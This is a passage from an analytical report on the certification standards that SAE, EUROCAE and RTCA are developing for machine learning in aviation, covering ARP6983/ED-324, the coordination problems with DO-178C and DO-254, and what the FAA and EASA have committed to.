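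A sensible standard needs both kinds of evidence, and Draft 7 appears to require both. There is still dispute over how much of the evidence must come from the installed system and how far good process records can make up for limited testing. The public descriptions of the draft don't settle either question.

### Planned follow-up reports

EUROCAE lists five further reports from the working group, all still in draft in October 2026.

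| Subject | Target date |
|---|---|
| Human factors in safety-related AI systems (ER-43) | 31 December 2026 |
| Information security in developing AI systems | 31 December 2026 |
| Supporting information for ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |
| Use cases for ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |
| Reinforcement learning and the gaps in ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |

The reports on human factors and security cover the two subjects that Draft 7 leaves out. Their titles call them assessments of concerns, so detailed guidance may take longer. The use cases would show how to apply the standard to particular systems. In August 2025 the committee still planned to publish the use cases in the second quarter of 2026, so companies may have to apply the first issue for some months without official worked examples.

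In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards instead of from labelled answers. The model's own actions help determine which situations it meets in training, so a team could not simply check a fixed set of labelled images against the operating conditions. The committee intends to cover such techniques in a second issue of the standard. EASA's June 2026 concept paper already extends to reinforcement learning, as Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

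## RTCA's part and the coordination between the bodies, 2023 to 2026

Under the joint committee's draft, engineers would implement every finished model according to DO-178C or DO-254, both RTCA documents. RTCA does not appear to have a formal part in writing the draft, but since 2023 it has run workshops on AI and met SAE to discuss how their work fits together.

### Workshops but no committee

Nearly 200 people attended RTCA's AI workshop in November 2023. According to RTCA, Rebecca Morrison, its senior director of standards, said the workshop aimed to define how AI would affect RTCA's standards, identify documents the industry could use, and start drafting terms of reference. Terms of reference set an RTCA committee's tasks and deadlines, so RTCA was at least considering committee work on AI.

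George Romanski, an FAA adviser on aircraft software, described the difficulty of certifying software that relies on unstructured data. Trung Pham, an FAA adviser on AI, stressed traceability and said that existing regulations would need to change. Participants also worried that overly detailed standards could stifle innovation. Terry McVenes, then RTCA's president, ended the workshop by committing to coordinate with other standards organisations and avoid duplicating their work.

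Another workshop in 2024 drew more than 100 people, according to RTCA's *Webinar Taps FAA Chief Scientist for Perspective on Assuring Safety of AI/ML* (2024). At the webinar in August, Pham said the FAA wanted to use existing regulation as far as possible and proceed in small steps. Pham also said that one of the challenges was coordinating to reduce the risk of duplicated effort.

RTCA's president, Carol Huegel, told the Program Management Committee (PMC) that staff had visited members in April and June 2025 to learn what they needed on AI and standards. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Summary* (2025) calls this a "listen and learn tour". In November RTCA held an in-person AI workshop for invited members. The FAA could not attend because of the US government shutdown, so RTCA arranged a follow-up meeting with it for 7 January 2026. Huegel called the workshop productive, but RTCA's *Program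 Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for December does not report its conclusions. Huegel also promised a series of AI sessions for early 2026, and in March she announced more AI workshops for the first half of the year.

By June 2026 none of this had visibly led to an AI committee. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Agenda* (2026) for 23 June lists no AI committee or document. The FAA's list of RTCA work in progress, which RTCA published the same month, has no AI document either. RTCA does not appear to have published a summary of the June meeting or any record of the one planned for 24 September, so it may have made a decision since.

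RTCA has not said publicly why it has no AI committee. The reason is more likely to be the work already under way elsewhere than slow procedure at RTCA. SAE and EUROCAE had started four years before RTCA's workshop, and a rival standard would have broken McVenes's commitment. RTCA can set up a committee quickly. In December 2025 its staff proposed one on distance-measuring equipment, with four letters of support and no one to lead it, and PMC members approved its terms of reference by ballot before their March meeting.

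### What RTCA has said about SAE

In December 2025 Huegel told the PMC that RTCA had recently met SAE. Both organisations intended their work on AI and aviation safety to be complementary, with no overlap.

Three months later, Steve Horvath of the avionics company Garmin asked the PMC whether another SAE group, G-10S, was coordinating with SC-186, the RTCA committee on the system by which aircraft broadcast their positions. Morrison replied that RTCA has no formal coordination relationship with SAE, although SC-186's leaders could invite individual experts to take part in a limited way. The exchange, in RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026) for March, did not concern AI or G-34, but Morrison's answer was about SAE as a whole, so it presumably applies to G-34 too.

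The two statements are compatible, because Huegel reported an intention and Morrison said no formal arrangement existed for carrying it out. The December summary does not specify who would look for overlaps or what would happen if someone found one.

RTCA's relationship with EUROCAE is much closer. The two meet annually to coordinate, and at the October 2025 meeting they agreed to revise their instructions for running joint groups. EUROCAE staff also report to the PMC at its regular meetings.

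EUROCAE is also SAE's partner on machine learning, so it takes part in all the work that the draft depends on at item level.

| Subject | RTCA | EUROCAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (ARP6983 / ED-324) | None | WG-114 | G-34 |
| Aircraft software (DO-178C / ED-12C) | SC-240 | WG-117 | None |
| Electronic hardware (DO-254 / ED-80) | SC-243 | WG-128 | None |

EUROCAE's Technical Advisory Committee approves the terms of the organisation's working groups, so it is well placed to notice a clash between the documents. It could change EUROCAE's own plans but could not decide for RTCA or SAE.

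### Possible conflicts with DO-178C and DO-254

In its slides, the joint committee says that a deployed machine learning model "is software". SAE International and EUROCAE also present it as an advantage that the draft does not change the existing standards. This works only if the draft and the existing standards treat the model the same way.

ARP6983 and DO-178C could conflict over how to treat a model's weights. The ARP6983 draft would pass the weights to programmers as part of the model description. Dmitriev and colleagues avoided treating weights as parameter data under DO-178C, because a team could not fully verify a large network that way. If RTCA later published an explanation that classed weights as parameter data, a company could follow ARP6983 and still not comply with DO-178C. There is no public record of such a conflict so far.

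No published procedure specifies who would settle it. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240* (2024) requires the software committee to report any contradiction between its new documents and DO-178C to the PMC as early as possible, and to consult the PMC before writing anything that would supersede an existing publication. These rules apply to SC-240 and its EUROCAE partner but do not mention G-34 or WG-114. The PMC approved new terms for SC-240 in December 2025, and these may differ.

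Less formally, G-34 or a manufacturer could ask SC-240 how DO-178C applies to a model's weights, since SC-240 answers questions about RTCA's software documents, according to RTCA's *SC-240, Aviation Software Standards*. RTCA's *Forum for Aeronautical Software* describes a joint user group with EUROCAE that discusses new technologies and writes short papers on them. RTCA and EUROCAE asked this group in 2019 whether their software standards suited uncrewed aircraft, and its answers led to the creation of SC-240. They could ask it the same question about machine learning. In an aircraft project, the regulator would decide, as the FAA did in its issue paper for Collins Aerospace.

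Conflicts could also arise because RTCA is revising its documents while the joint committee finishes the draft. In December 2025 the PMC accepted SC-240's plans to revise three companions to DO-178C. The meeting record does not mention revising DO-178C itself.

| Document | Subject | Possible effect on machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | Qualifying software tools | Could change the evidence needed for a tool that turns a model description into code |
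| DO-331 | Model-based development | Could change the level D method of Dmitriev and colleagues, which treats a network as a design model |
| DO-248C | Explanations of DO-178C and its ground counterpart | Could clarify whether weights count as parameter data |

The effects in the last column are only possibilities. The public record does not show that SC-240 has discussed machine learning in connection with any of the three.

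SC-240's other main project, DO-395, may matter sooner. It will be a supplement to DO-178C on using commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software. Much of the software that runs neural networks is open source, so a team putting some of it on an aircraft could need DO-395 as well as ARP6983. The 2024 terms limited the first release to levels C and D, close to the draft's limit, and left levels A and B to a second release in 2027. When Horvath asked about the higher levels, Brenda Ocker of the FAA replied that the agency wanted to see the final document and how industry used it before deciding.

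DO-254, the hardware standard, dates from April 2000 and is now under revision. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 243* (2024) called for the hardware committee to produce a strategy for updating it, and gave model-based development as an example of a topic that might need more guidance. The revision could affect neural networks that run on custom chips. SC-243 has to coordinate with SC-240 and a DO-254 user group. Its terms list SAE's ARP4754B as an input for defining where system work ends and hardware work begins, but do not mention G-34. By June 2026 the FAA's list showed DO-254A and a supporting document in progress.

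Security may be the area where the bodies are most likely to duplicate work. The joint committee's slides list the FAA, EASA, the international standards body ISO and two SAE groups as outside contacts for its planned security report. The list ends in "etc." and does not include RTCA, whose committee SC-216 writes security standards for aircraft systems. If the report proposed its own method for assessing threats to training data, manufacturers might have to reconcile it with SC-216's.

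### Coordination problems on record

RTCA's minutes do record trouble with SAE groups on other subjects. In June 2025 Kyle McMullen, chair of the environmental testing committee SC-135, asked the PMC for help with the fire section of DO-160. The committee was struggling to satisfy both the FAA and EASA, and was concerned that a standard from SAE's A-22 group might supersede parts of the section. RTCA convened a temporary group with the FAA, EASA and EUROCAE. On 12 August the group agreed that SC-135 would drop two of the section's categories and align the third with the FAA's fire test handbook.

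The temporary group took less than seven weeks, which suggests that RTCA, EUROCAE and the regulators can resolve a technical dispute quickly once someone raises it. But the minutes do not list SAE among the participants, and the committee had to learn of SAE's draft informally.

Morrison's suggested alternative of inviting individual experts has a mixed record. SC-135 invited members of SAE's A-10 group to help with a report on high-voltage power, but none had accepted by September, according to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for that month. In December the subgroup's leader said it had been coordinating with A-10 members through such invitations, but did not say whether any had joined. McMullen had earlier blamed limited support for the work partly on other standards organisations covering the same topic.

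Despite RTCA's formal ties with EUROCAE, Huegel mistakenly told the PMC in December 2025 that EUROCAE intended to close WG-75, RTCA's partner on a collision-avoidance standard. Later in the same meeting, Anna Guegan of EUROCAE said that it had no such plan. EUROCAE could correct the error within a few hours because it had a regular place on the agenda, which SAE does not have.

Specialists may also have too many committees to follow. The team building the runway detector would need to keep up with G-34 and SC-240, and with SC-243 if it used a custom chip. No one appears to have measured how much this costs companies or how many people belong to more than one of these groups. However, in March 2026 RTCA's committee on radar altimeters listed the availability of experts as a risk because other industry work was competing for their time.

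Some people already connect the groups. EUROCAE lists David Redman of the research cooperative AVSI as document editor for WG-114, and he attended the PMC meeting in June 2025, although the minutes record no remarks from him. Pham spoke at RTCA's events and invited the joint committee to present its draft at the FAA's meeting in August 2025. Such contacts help, but they depend on these people staying in their jobs.

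### What the regulators have committed to

Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have publicly committed to accepting ARP6983 / ED-324. Staff from both agencies have taken part in the joint committee, but their participation does not bind the agencies. It would also be hard for a regulator to promise to accept a text that may still change.

EASA is developing its own requirements at the same time. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing draft specifications and guidance on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. In June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which gives companies guidance before formal rules exist. The concept paper includes reinforcement learning, which ED-324's first issue does not, so even if fully accepted, that issue would not cover everything EASA is considering.

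EUROCAE told the PMC in June 2025 that EASA recognises EUROCAE documents three years after publication on average. At that rate, EASA would recognise ED-324 at the end of 2029 if it were published at the end of 2026. Recognition could come sooner because EASA has followed the work since the beginning, or later if EASA wants the standard to match its own final rules. A company could still propose ED-324 for a particular project before EASA recognises it.

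The FAA began its work on AI policy after an advisory committee called for it in 2022. According to Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, the agency appointed a chief scientific adviser on AI that June and started writing its roadmap in May 2023. The roadmap, published in 2024, sets out principles for assuring the safety of AI. Pham said at RTCA's webinar that the FAA would soon add technical papers on developing machine learning software and on how example systems relate to standards such as DO-178C.

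The FAA intends to learn from individual projects before it writes general policy, as Pham explained to Adams in *I'm Here to Learn*. The Collins project fits this approach, under which the FAA may approve several learned systems case by case before it decides on ARP6983. *Technical Discipline*, the FAA's page on machine learning, says that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". But given the agency's concern about the draft's emphasis on process, it might accept the new standard only with additions.

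The FAA publishes its plans for RTCA's documents. The June 2026 list links DO-395 to AC 20-115E, the next edition of the FAA's software circular. A year earlier, the FAA (2025) had called that revision only "potential". The list also links DO-254A to a new hardware circular, AC 20-152B. It covers only RTCA documents, so the absence of ARP6983 is not evidence of the FAA's intentions.

Industry groups could also influence the decision. The US Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) argues that regulators should judge AI by its role in the whole system and should not hold it to higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. It also wants limits on when regulators introduce new means of compliance. AIA's position is consistent with accepting ARP6983 if the standard requires only different evidence of the same level of safety, but would give it reason to object if the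 standard set a stricter safety target for learned systems than for conventional ones.

### One lead body or several

No organisation named in the public record has proposed putting a single body in charge of both machine learning and conventional software. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because one body could decide how DO-178C applies to a model's weights, keep the editions of its documents consistent and reduce the number of meetings specialists attend. RTCA would be a natural candidate because it already publishes DO-178C and DO-254, and so would EUROCAE because it already works on machine learning, software and hardware.

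However, a change of leadership now would probably delay the standard, because the joint committee has worked on AI since 2019 and has already put its draft through a first ballot. RTCA has also had delays, publishing 18 documents in 2025 when it had expected to publish 27. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for March records that SC-240 had moved back the dates for all its documents. The committee's report on future software standards, due in October 2024, reached the PMC in December 2025.

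The organisations favour the current division of work. McVenes and Huegel both described the work as complementary, and the joint committee presents its draft as filling a gap between existing standards. The division also has a technical basis, because much of the difficulty with machine learning lies in defining operating conditions and collecting data. These tasks come before the software team starts work and are closer to SAE's system-level guidance than to DO-178C.

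Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* reports the view of Damush, an industry speaker, that regulatory agility will matter more than new standards. Damush points out that regulations often allow methods "acceptable to the Administrator", the head of the FAA, so a company that can demonstrate safety does not have to wait for a standard. That is true of a single project, and the Collins approval shows that it can work at level D. It is less helpful to a small company that has no agreed method and would have to negotiate one with the FAA.

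A formal liaison between RTCA and the joint committee would bring many of the benefits of a single lead body without changing who leads. SC-243's terms already require it to coordinate with SC-240. RTCA could amend both committees' terms to require coordination with G-34 and WG-114 too, and SAE could give RTCA early notice of any passage that interprets DO-178C or DO-254. This would not guarantee agreement, but RTCA would learn of a conflict in time for the joint committee to change the text before publication.
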